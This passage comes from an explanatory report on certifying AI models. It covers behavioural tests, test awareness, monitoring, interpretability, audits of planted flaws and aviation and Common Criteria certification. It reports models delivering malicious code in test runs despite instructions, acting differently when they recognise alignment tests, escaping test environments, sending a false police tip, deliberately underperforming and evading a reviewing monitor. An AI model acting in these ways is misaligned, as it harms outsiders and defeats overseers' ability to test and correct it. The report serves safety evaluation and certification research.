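After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models also sometimes attacked in situations where they answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. A certifier therefore cannot rely on a model's answers to predict what it will do.

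Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replay. But it more often mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. They found the same difficulty in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. The table compares their results with those Anthropic reported in September for similar scenarios.

| Model | AISI: runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: runs with at least one severely harmful action |
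|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |

Both columns show a large drop after Mythos 5, but the two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. A certifier who had only one column would judge the model very differently depending on which one it was.

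AISI argues that the newer Claude models recognised alignment tests much more often, so it cannot confidently credit better alignment for the drop. The formula for the measured rate shows how much awareness would be needed to explain the drop. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. To produce a measured rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests. If it recognised 90%, its rate in the remaining runs would be 3%, a twentieth of Mythos 5's. This supports Anthropic's doubt, but it assumes that recognition is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise attack. If the model mainly recognised the tests in which it would have attacked, recognising about 60% of all tests would be enough. Mythos Preview's awareness was highest in some of the riskiest scenarios.

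More alignment exercises also reduced biased reasoning in versions of the same model, which suggests a cause for the improvement. But Anthropic measured this in simulations too, where recognising the simulation might have affected the model's behaviour. In every harmful run of Anthropic's September scenarios, the model said it believed something in the environment was fake, and it was right. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but nobody has established how large it is. AISI could not assess Mythos 5.1 independently before its release because Anthropic did not give it early access.

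### Realistic tests and recorded work

Testers could try to remove the signals that reveal a test, but this is difficult with capable agents. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. AISI also left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis because the model so often recognised the simulation. In Anthropic's simulations, a language model writes the "human" messages, and Anthropic has found that they can read as if a model wrote them.

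The July exercise used the real internet, which is how the model reached people outside the test. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations. These changes protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic, because they remove one of the few features that a simulation cannot fully copy.

Tests built from real usage avoid some of this. OpenAI has used simulations of its internal coding traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour. Testers can aim for the 0.76% rate of simulation awareness found in real internal traffic, since a perfectly realistic test should arouse no more suspicion than real work does. A developer could test the email assistant this way by having a new version continue from recorded conversations.

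Recorded work covers only situations that have already arisen, so the firm's old mail would not show how the assistant handles the first disputes after a merger. Another weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the new model in a replay has to continue from another model's actions and might never have got into that position itself. To know how far to trust forecasts from recorded work, a certifier would need to compare them with the failure rates that followed.

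### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures behaviour in use directly. Anthropic checked whether two of its existing monitors would have caught three of the September incidents. One monitor approves or blocks each action before it happens, and the other reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions blocked in advance | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it, with about 1% of actions flagged |
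| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it, with about 50% of actions flagged |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Mythos 5's written reasoning led the reviewing monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the evidence against the research model, so a developer would have to run the review both with the reasoning and without it.

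Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour seen in past incidents, but Anthropic built it after learning of them, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of failure.

Monitoring also needs to find failures quickly. Anthropic did not find one of the four September incidents, which happened in January, until August, before it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The false police tip went undetected or unreported for two months, and Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". If the email assistant leaked confidential messages for that long, the certifier would eventually learn from monitoring that the certificate was wrong, but the messages would already have left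 the firm.

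## What looking inside the network adds

An assistant that never forwards confidential mail and one that refrains from doing so only when it recognises a test can produce identical test results. But their weights must differ, so a certifier who understood the weights could tell the two apart. Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

Suppose a researcher reports that the email assistant protects confidential mail because certain neurons respond to the word "confidential" and suppress the tool that sends messages. To support a guarantee, this account would have to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the network actually works and doesn't just match its outputs. It would also have to be complete, because other neurons might switch the tool back on when a message claims to come from the chief executive. And it would have to hold for messages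 the researcher never studied, including those written by an attacker.

### Probes

As a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to detect a concept. A researcher could build one for confidentiality as follows:

1. Run the assistant on 1,000 confidential messages and 1,000 ordinary ones, and record the activations a1, a2 and so on in one layer.
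2. Find weights w1, w2 and so on, and a constant b, that make the score w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + b positive for confidential messages and negative for the rest.
3. Check the scores on messages that played no part in step 2.

A probe that reads two neurons, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, gives the activations (3, 1) a score of 4 and labels the message confidential. It gives the activations (1, 2) a score of −1 and labels that message ordinary.

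Probes use little enough compute to run on every message, and they can detect some hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search models for such behaviour, cites a case in which probes detected defection by "sleeper agents". These are models with planted bad behaviour that a trigger sets off.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about confidentiality, but not that the assistant uses that information to decide what to forward. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies confidentiality, such as a red banner on every confidential message in its training data. Probes also can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

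### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for could instead work out what each neuron represents. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but most seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where the first neuron's activation is nonzero in all three.

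A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It converts the list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(E × a + c)

rebuilt a = D × f + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d to make the following total small:

squared difference between a and rebuilt a + λ × (sum of the features)

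The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. In the small example, it could rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from one feature that stands for the second concept. People or another AI system then label each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Researchers can also amplify a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature influences behaviour, which a probe's score cannot show.

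But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3%. The rebuilt activations also differ from the real ones, and the difference could contain the behaviour a certifier is worried about. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests unlike those in their training data. The team then cut back its research on autoencoders.

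Recent work suggests that neurons may be less mixed than most researchers thought. Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, and Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for other models, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces. Explanations would then be more faithful, but still incomplete. At Cammarata's rate, a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 1,000 without a clear main job, and knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them together produce a decision.

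### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Amodei gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which then combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Researchers usually look for a circuit in four steps:

1. Collect inputs that show the behaviour.
2. Treat the network as a graph of components and connections.
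3. Estimate how much each component matters to the behaviour, for example by switching it off, and keep the most important ones.
4. Check that the behaviour survives when only those components are active.

The result depends heavily on the inputs collected in the first step. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that one widely used method finds very different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. Other researchers found that an explanation can match a network on the original data but fail on new data. Several circuits may therefore fit what a certifier has observed, and the certifier cannot know which will fit the next input.

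Anani and colleagues address the first of these problems by repeating the search on random parts of the data. In their main image experiments, they deleted each example with probability p = 0.6, looked for a circuit in what remained, and did this 1,000 times. They kept a component only if they could be confident that it would appear in more than a share τ = 0.95 of such searches. They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the component would stay in the circuit after up to r changes to the original examples, where

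r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

Here r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. With larger collections of examples, the method can support up to 59 changes.

This certifies a list of components, not what the network will do. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits were right 95% of the time and the full network 78%. On a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, the circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails does not faithfully describe the network, though Anani and colleagues take such results as a sign that the circuits capture the real concept. The test was also lenient because it gave each circuit only photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues warn against treating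 certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use formal verification to prove that a given circuit remains faithful to the network under small changes to the input. Such a proof is closer to what a certifier needs, but so far they have produced one only for small image classifiers.

### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of how a network works into a guarantee about the network itself. They trained 151 small single-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

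Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do this. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the model copies the number that receives the most. If the input is 5, 60, 12 and 58, about 92% of the attention goes to 60 and nearly all the rest to 58, so the model outputs 60. The order of the numbers in the input has little effect.

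The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs it on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. To cover the input 5, 60, 12, 58, it checks simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers but contain at most one other value, such as 5, 60, 5, 58 and 12, 60, 12, 58. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length. Even shorter proofs avoid checking these cases one by one because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

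| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the link between size and attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the proofs differ. When two terms depend on the same quantity, the refinement in the third row moves the shared part into one of them. This removes much of the unnecessary looseness in the bound, a problem that interval arithmetic also has.

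Unexplained parts of the network weaken the guarantee in a similar way, because the proof must allow for the most harm they could do. Suppose 10,000 components each push the output up or down by 1 for no known reason. If the pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 100. In the worst case, they all point the same way and the total is 10,000. If the pushes are in fact unrelated, a model that gives the right answer by a margin of 500 would almost never fail, but the proof could not show this.

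Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny models. The pattern that links attention to size was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the others should introduce little error. But to keep the proof short, they had to approximate several matrices separately and assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A large language model has many more layers in which errors could build up.

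The proofs also show how good an explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations from any source. A vague or wrong explanation of the mechanism would produce a long proof or a weak guarantee, but its flaws might go unnoticed in a diagram with plausible labels.

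### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to do this. Its algorithms treat quantities inside a network as independent unless an explanation gives a reason to connect them. For the 10,000 unexplained pushes, such an algorithm would estimate a total of around 100.

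ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, random testing would need about 10^18 trials to measure the chance of all three. Somebody who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about 3 million trials in total, and multiply to get 10^−18. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the estimate's accuracy depends on correctly explaining how the conditions are related.

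ARC wants an algorithm, rather than people, to find and use these explanations. It expects them to be as large as the network and possibly as hard to read.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose single-token outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each combination of model and input type, then allowed each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

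One approach searches for inputs that produce the rare output by sampling from an altered source in which such inputs are more common, then correcting for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the altered source, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other approach extrapolates from activations recorded on ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, so 65,536 recorded activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Some of these may produce the rare output even though no recorded activation did.

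Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching worked better. But searching fails when the dangerous input is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash's output as random. Estimates from activations might therefore show the risk of a failure that no tester could trigger.

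Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improved the estimates on the same kind of small model. Their method moves towards the rare event in stages. If, at each of six stages, a tenth of the remaining simulated activations pass the threshold, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This was often more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate. The earlier method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, as a certifier's probably would. Neither method gives a proven upper limit, because both assume a simplified distribution of activations.

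ARC's clearest success so far is a method that estimates a network's average output without sample runs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and use the weights to calculate the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations in turn. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. For rare events, a calculation using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs was typically within 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000.

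All of these networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the method does not take into account, and Wu and colleagues expect to need a record of the training to find it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another reason to need this record. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that no efficient algorithm can extract more from its code than from running it. Nobody could explain a network scrambled in this way from its finished weights. ARC therefore hopes to watch training and note each piece of structure as it forms. A certifier who relied on this method would need access to the training run as well as the finished network.

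*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* warns that an algorithm that looks for the causes of good performance in training may ignore a network's plan to misbehave later, because the plan contributes nothing to that performance. An ARC researcher replied on the same page that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, still gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He observes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can work out how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by analysing the model's workings, so they have to run it and count the problems it solves.

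### Audits of models with planted flaws

Even without a full explanation, looking inside a model may help investigators find out what is wrong with it. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

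Amodei says some of the successful teams in a similar exercise at Anthropic made good use of interpretability tools. But the winning teams in Marks and colleagues' game also had the training data, so their success does not show how much the tools contributed. Four teams are also too few to establish a success rate, since three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%.

In a second, harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which models in a set were deliberately underperforming. Prompts and replies alone were not enough to identify them. Probes and autoencoders later had some success, but by then the team knew which models were which. A certifier would need these tools to work without that knowledge.

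The difficulty of an audit also depends on how well the model hides its flaw. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. *AuditBench* excludes models that readily confess, because they are poor substitutes for models that conceal something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary greatly with how researchers plant the behaviour, and that nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted flaws will find ones that arise naturally.

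Some tools can also inherit the flaw they are supposed to detect. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave small models a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines and then built oracles from those models. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but could detect the other one. A developer who builds an oracle from a new version of the email assistant may therefore get a tool that misses that version's worst fault.

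### What a clean scan is worth

At present, interpretability supports detection better than explanation, and it supports guarantees only for very small networks. Anthropic's goal is also detection. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and hoped eventually for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. Even if Anthropic detects most problems, an attacker could still exploit any one that it misses.

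Detection is still valuable when behavioural tests provide no evidence. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the email assistant is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only in tests. If the model recognises every test, the chance remains 10% after clean results. But suppose a scan of its activations flags 80% of deceptive models and 10% of sound ones. A clean scan is then 4.5 times as likely from a sound model as from a deceptive one (0.9/0.2), and the chance that the assistant is deceptive falls to about 2.4%. If the scan flags only 30% of deceptive models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

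The certifier therefore needs to know the scan's detection rate, and so far researchers can measure it only on models with planted flaws. They could get better evidence by scanning models before release, recording the faults they expect, and comparing these with the faults that users and monitors later find. Anthropic's incidents of 2026 would be useful test cases, because the flaws arose in ordinary training and investigators now know what to look for. To avoid the weakness of the sandbagging game, the people running the scans should not know which models were involved.

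## How aviation and security certifiers judge trained components

Aviation authorities and security laboratories have certified software for decades, largely by examining its design, but that doesn't work for a trained network. Aviation regulators are writing new rules in response, while security certifiers still mainly use a standard made for conventional products.

### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

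American and European authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. Engineers first assign the software a level based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers catastrophic failures, which must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Level D covers minor failures, such as those that give the crew a little extra work.

Suppose a program must warn the pilots when the landing gear is up below 500 feet. At Level A, the work runs roughly as follows:

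1. Engineers write down this requirement and break it into detailed requirements that are precise enough to program from.
2. Programmers write the code and record which lines implement which detailed requirement.
3. Testers derive tests from the requirements, including abnormal cases such as a failed altitude sensor.
4. The testers measure which parts of the code their tests exercised. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Here that takes three tests: gear up at 400 feet, gear down at 400 feet, and gear up at 600 feet.

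If the tests don't run a line of code, engineers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line does something nobody asked for. An approved program can still be wrong, but it should contain no hidden response to an unusual situation.

A network's weights can't be traced to detailed requirements because it has none, and measuring test coverage reveals almost nothing about it. The iris network performs the same 28 multiplications for every flower, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for two helicopter makers and the avionics firm Collins Aerospace.

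The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE jointly reviewed the existing standards. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), also sets out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review concluded that traditional methods alone could not provide enough confidence. About two decades earlier, Kurd and Kelly had already observed in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that safety-critical industries used networks only as advisers, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger role.

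### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to examine the data and the training instead. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples will "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". EASA's approach, called learning assurance, is a set of planned checks meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers must show that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new cases and tolerates disturbed inputs.

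The first task is to declare the operational design domain. Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images to guide a landing. The aircraft maker might declare that the whole system is for daylight landings on paved runways. The network's developers must then translate this into conditions on images, such as the height of the sun, the distance to the runway and the amount of haze. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on this translation.

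The data must then represent the domain. If engineers describe landings by eight quantities and split each into five ranges, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. A test set of 30,000 images can include at most 7.7% of them. It could still include all 700 pairs of ranges from different quantities, and so expose a network that fails on wet runways at dusk, but it could miss a failure that also requires haze. Counting combinations also doesn't help with a factor that nobody listed, such as a new style of runway marking.

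EASA also wants developers to document how they produced each version, from the raw data through the training runs to the final model. This record replaces the trace from requirement to code. It helps investigators explain a fault afterwards, but not predict it.

EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation as well as tests on independent data. To demonstrate robustness, developers must show that the model maintains its performance despite noise and unusual conditions. Explanations must help engineers investigate the model's behaviour and help pilots judge when to rely on its output. Where engineers cannot fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

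EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour once the system is approved and in service. The system must also record enough data for accident investigators. If the manufacturer changes the computer that runs the network, it must work out which parts of the evidence to produce again.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first consider only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, and none at Level A or B. The amount of testing required may explain why these levels are hard. Regulators usually expect a Level C failure at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and by the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could log those hours in one year. Level B failures must be about 100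 times rarer, so the same fleet would need about 100 years.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find out whether developers could meet these demands. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) tried methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

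For moderately sized networks, generalisation bounds could be precise and gave some confidence that test performance would persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive, and some measures based on the size of the weights even rated models as worse when they generalised better. This agrees with learning theory, in which the margin grows with the length of a network's description. EASA's guidance therefore calls for a number that mathematicians can usefully supply for a small network with a few numerical inputs, but often not for a deep network that recognises runways.

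Galibert and colleagues had similar trouble measuring whether data were complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence this, but no method they tried could isolate even a few. Experts still had to interpret the results. Most robustness properties that tools could verify were local.

They also question what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. A damage detector with that score might miss one in twenty marks of every kind, or it might find every dent and miss every lightning strike. The second pattern would be far more dangerous if the maintenance crew relied on the detector.

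Learning assurance is still useful, because several imperfect methods can expose different faults. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. But combining methods does not produce a failure rate, so the certifier still has to judge whether the combination is good enough.

### Rules in draft and one agreed method

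EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets general requirements, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September.

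In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which gives applicants guidance until formal rules exist. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Issue 03 extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026), and to reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry's standard, ED-324, is still a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but *EUROCAE's WG-114* page now gives 31 December as the target. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because its drafters have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

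The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. It wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The concern is reasonable because, although DO-178C also relies heavily on a careful process, decades of flying suggest that its process produces reliable software, and learning assurance has no comparable record. Kurd and Kelly had also wanted safety arguments about the network itself, in addition to evidence of a careful process.

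The FAA has meanwhile worked through individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how the company could demonstrate that a small network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the conditions:

- The function is at Level D and only gives advice, so the pilot always decides.
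- Collins documented the network's design, its operational design domain, its training data and how it was trained.
- Test results had to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.
- The network received no relaxation of the rules for being only one part of a larger system.

This is an approved method of showing compliance, not yet an approved product on an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work mentions none.

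The project also suited a network unusually well. At Level D, DO-178C does not require engineers to trace code to detailed requirements or to measure coverage, so the two steps that fail for networks do not apply. If the developers still have the old algorithm, they can also use it to calculate the right answer for any input. The developers of a runway detector have no such algorithm, which is why they need a network.

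Most of this work concerns accidents. The Aerospace Industries Association warned in *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) that the standards groups were not considering deliberate attacks, and urged them to consider them before the first edition. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security, also due at the end of 2026.

### How Common Criteria works

Security certifiers start by considering the attacker. Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

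The developer first writes a security target, which describes the exact product under evaluation (the "target of evaluation"), the threats it must resist, its security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. Buyers need to read this document closely because a firm could define the target of evaluation as only the filter on the email assistant's outgoing mail. The certificate might then be sound but cover nothing the network does.

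The developer also chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7, which determines how closely the evaluators examine the product. At level 1 they work mainly from the user documentation and a basic description of what the product does. From level 2 they examine its design, and from level 4 its source code. Level 7 requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means more thorough scrutiny but doesn't guarantee a more secure product, because the developer may promise very little in the security target.

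The evaluators then look for weaknesses, attack the product and score how much effort each successful attack needs. They add points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. For example, an expert with some confidential documentation might take between one and two months to write an email that makes the assistant leak a contract.

| Factor | First attack | Points | After publication | Points |
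|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months | 7 | Less than a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | None | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Anyone can send mail | 0 | Anyone can send mail | 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 0 | Ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | | 0 |

A standard level 4 evaluation requires resistance to any attack that scores below 14, so the assistant would pass if this were the easiest attack. It would fail at the two highest levels, where the threshold is 25, and at every level once somebody published the email.

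This approach suits a trained model better than a failure rate does, because it measures the attacker's effort. But the score applies only to attacks the evaluators found or could foresee. They can search the design and code of ordinary software for weak points, such as a missing check on input length, but with a language model they mostly have to try messages.

### Which steps carry over

| Step in an evaluation | With a trained model |
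|---|---|
| Identify the exact product | Carries over, if the record includes the weights, instructions, filters and connected tools |
| State the threats and the security functions | Carries over for precise rules, such as the one about confidential mail |
| Control versions and delivery | Carries over, but the training data also need protection |
| Attack the product | Carries over, with less help from the design in choosing attacks |
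| Follow each security function through the design to the code | Needs a readable design |
| Show that nothing can bypass or tamper with the security functions | Needs a readable design |
| Work out which functions a change affects | Needs a readable design |

The step about bypassing is especially hard for a language model. An operating system can keep a user's data separate from the instructions that enforce its security, and evaluators can inspect the code that separates them. The email assistant processes the firm's instructions and a stranger's message with the same weights. Developers can train it to give the firm's instructions priority, but evaluators cannot identify a component that enforces that priority.

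A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the developer changes the product, the developer analyses the effect on security. If the effect is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse results for the unaffected parts. After retraining, the laboratory could not safely treat any part of a neural network as unaffected. A company that updates its model every month would therefore need a new evaluation each time or have to sell customers an old version.

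The closest precedent is biometric recognition. Common Criteria evaluations already cover phones that unlock by recognising a finger or a face, which manufacturers commonly do with trained models. The evaluation combines measured error rates with separate tests using fakes, such as artificial fingers.

This works partly because the task is narrow. The model makes one decision, testers can tell the right answer from who is holding the phone, and conventional code limits the number of attempts. If a phone requires the passcode after five failures, a stranger with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt has about a 0.05% chance of getting in. No comparably well-known Common Criteria certificate covers what a large language model will do in open conversation.

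### Declared limits and fallbacks

Both regimes deal with novelty mainly by limiting what they approve. An aviation approval applies only within the operational design domain, and the FAA classes whatever a model does outside it as unintended behaviour. In Common Criteria, the assumptions in the security target limit the certificate in a similar way. If the target assumes that only trained administrators can change the product's settings, the certificate does not cover the product's use at a firm that lets everyone change them.

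A limit protects users only if the system stays safe when the limit is exceeded. Kurd and Kelly proposed that a network should either detect and suppress inputs outside its specified set, or remain in a safe state when it receives them. They also suggested monitoring the output in case an ordinary input produces a hazardous one. A Common Criteria security target can similarly require a product to stay secure when part of it fails. The phone does this by asking for the passcode, which works regardless of the face in front of the camera.

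In the Collins project, the fallback is the pilot, who can choose an altitude without a recommendation. That is easy to arrange for cruising advice, when the pilot has time to think, but harder for a system that guides a landing, when the pilot may have only seconds to notice an error and take over. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and wants authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

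The fallback also works only if the system can detect that the network has left its approved conditions. Software can easily check an altitude against its limit, but it may miss an unfamiliar runway marking, and the network may still report the runway's position with its usual confidence. The fallback then has to rely on independent evidence, such as a radio landing aid whose reading disagrees with the camera.

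## What a security certificate for a general-purpose model would require

The maker of a runway detector can declare that it is only for daylight landings on paved runways, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable range of conditions to declare, because customers use the same model to summarise contracts, write software and plan holidays. A list of approved subjects would not help much, since an attacker can put a hostile instruction in a message about any of them.

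Brinsa argues that approval should cover a documented combination of the model, the actions it may take and the controls around it. A security certificate would also need a threat model. The certificate would mainly limit what the system can do, whereas an operational design domain limits what a system encounters. Ordinary software can enforce limits on actions even when nobody can predict the next message.

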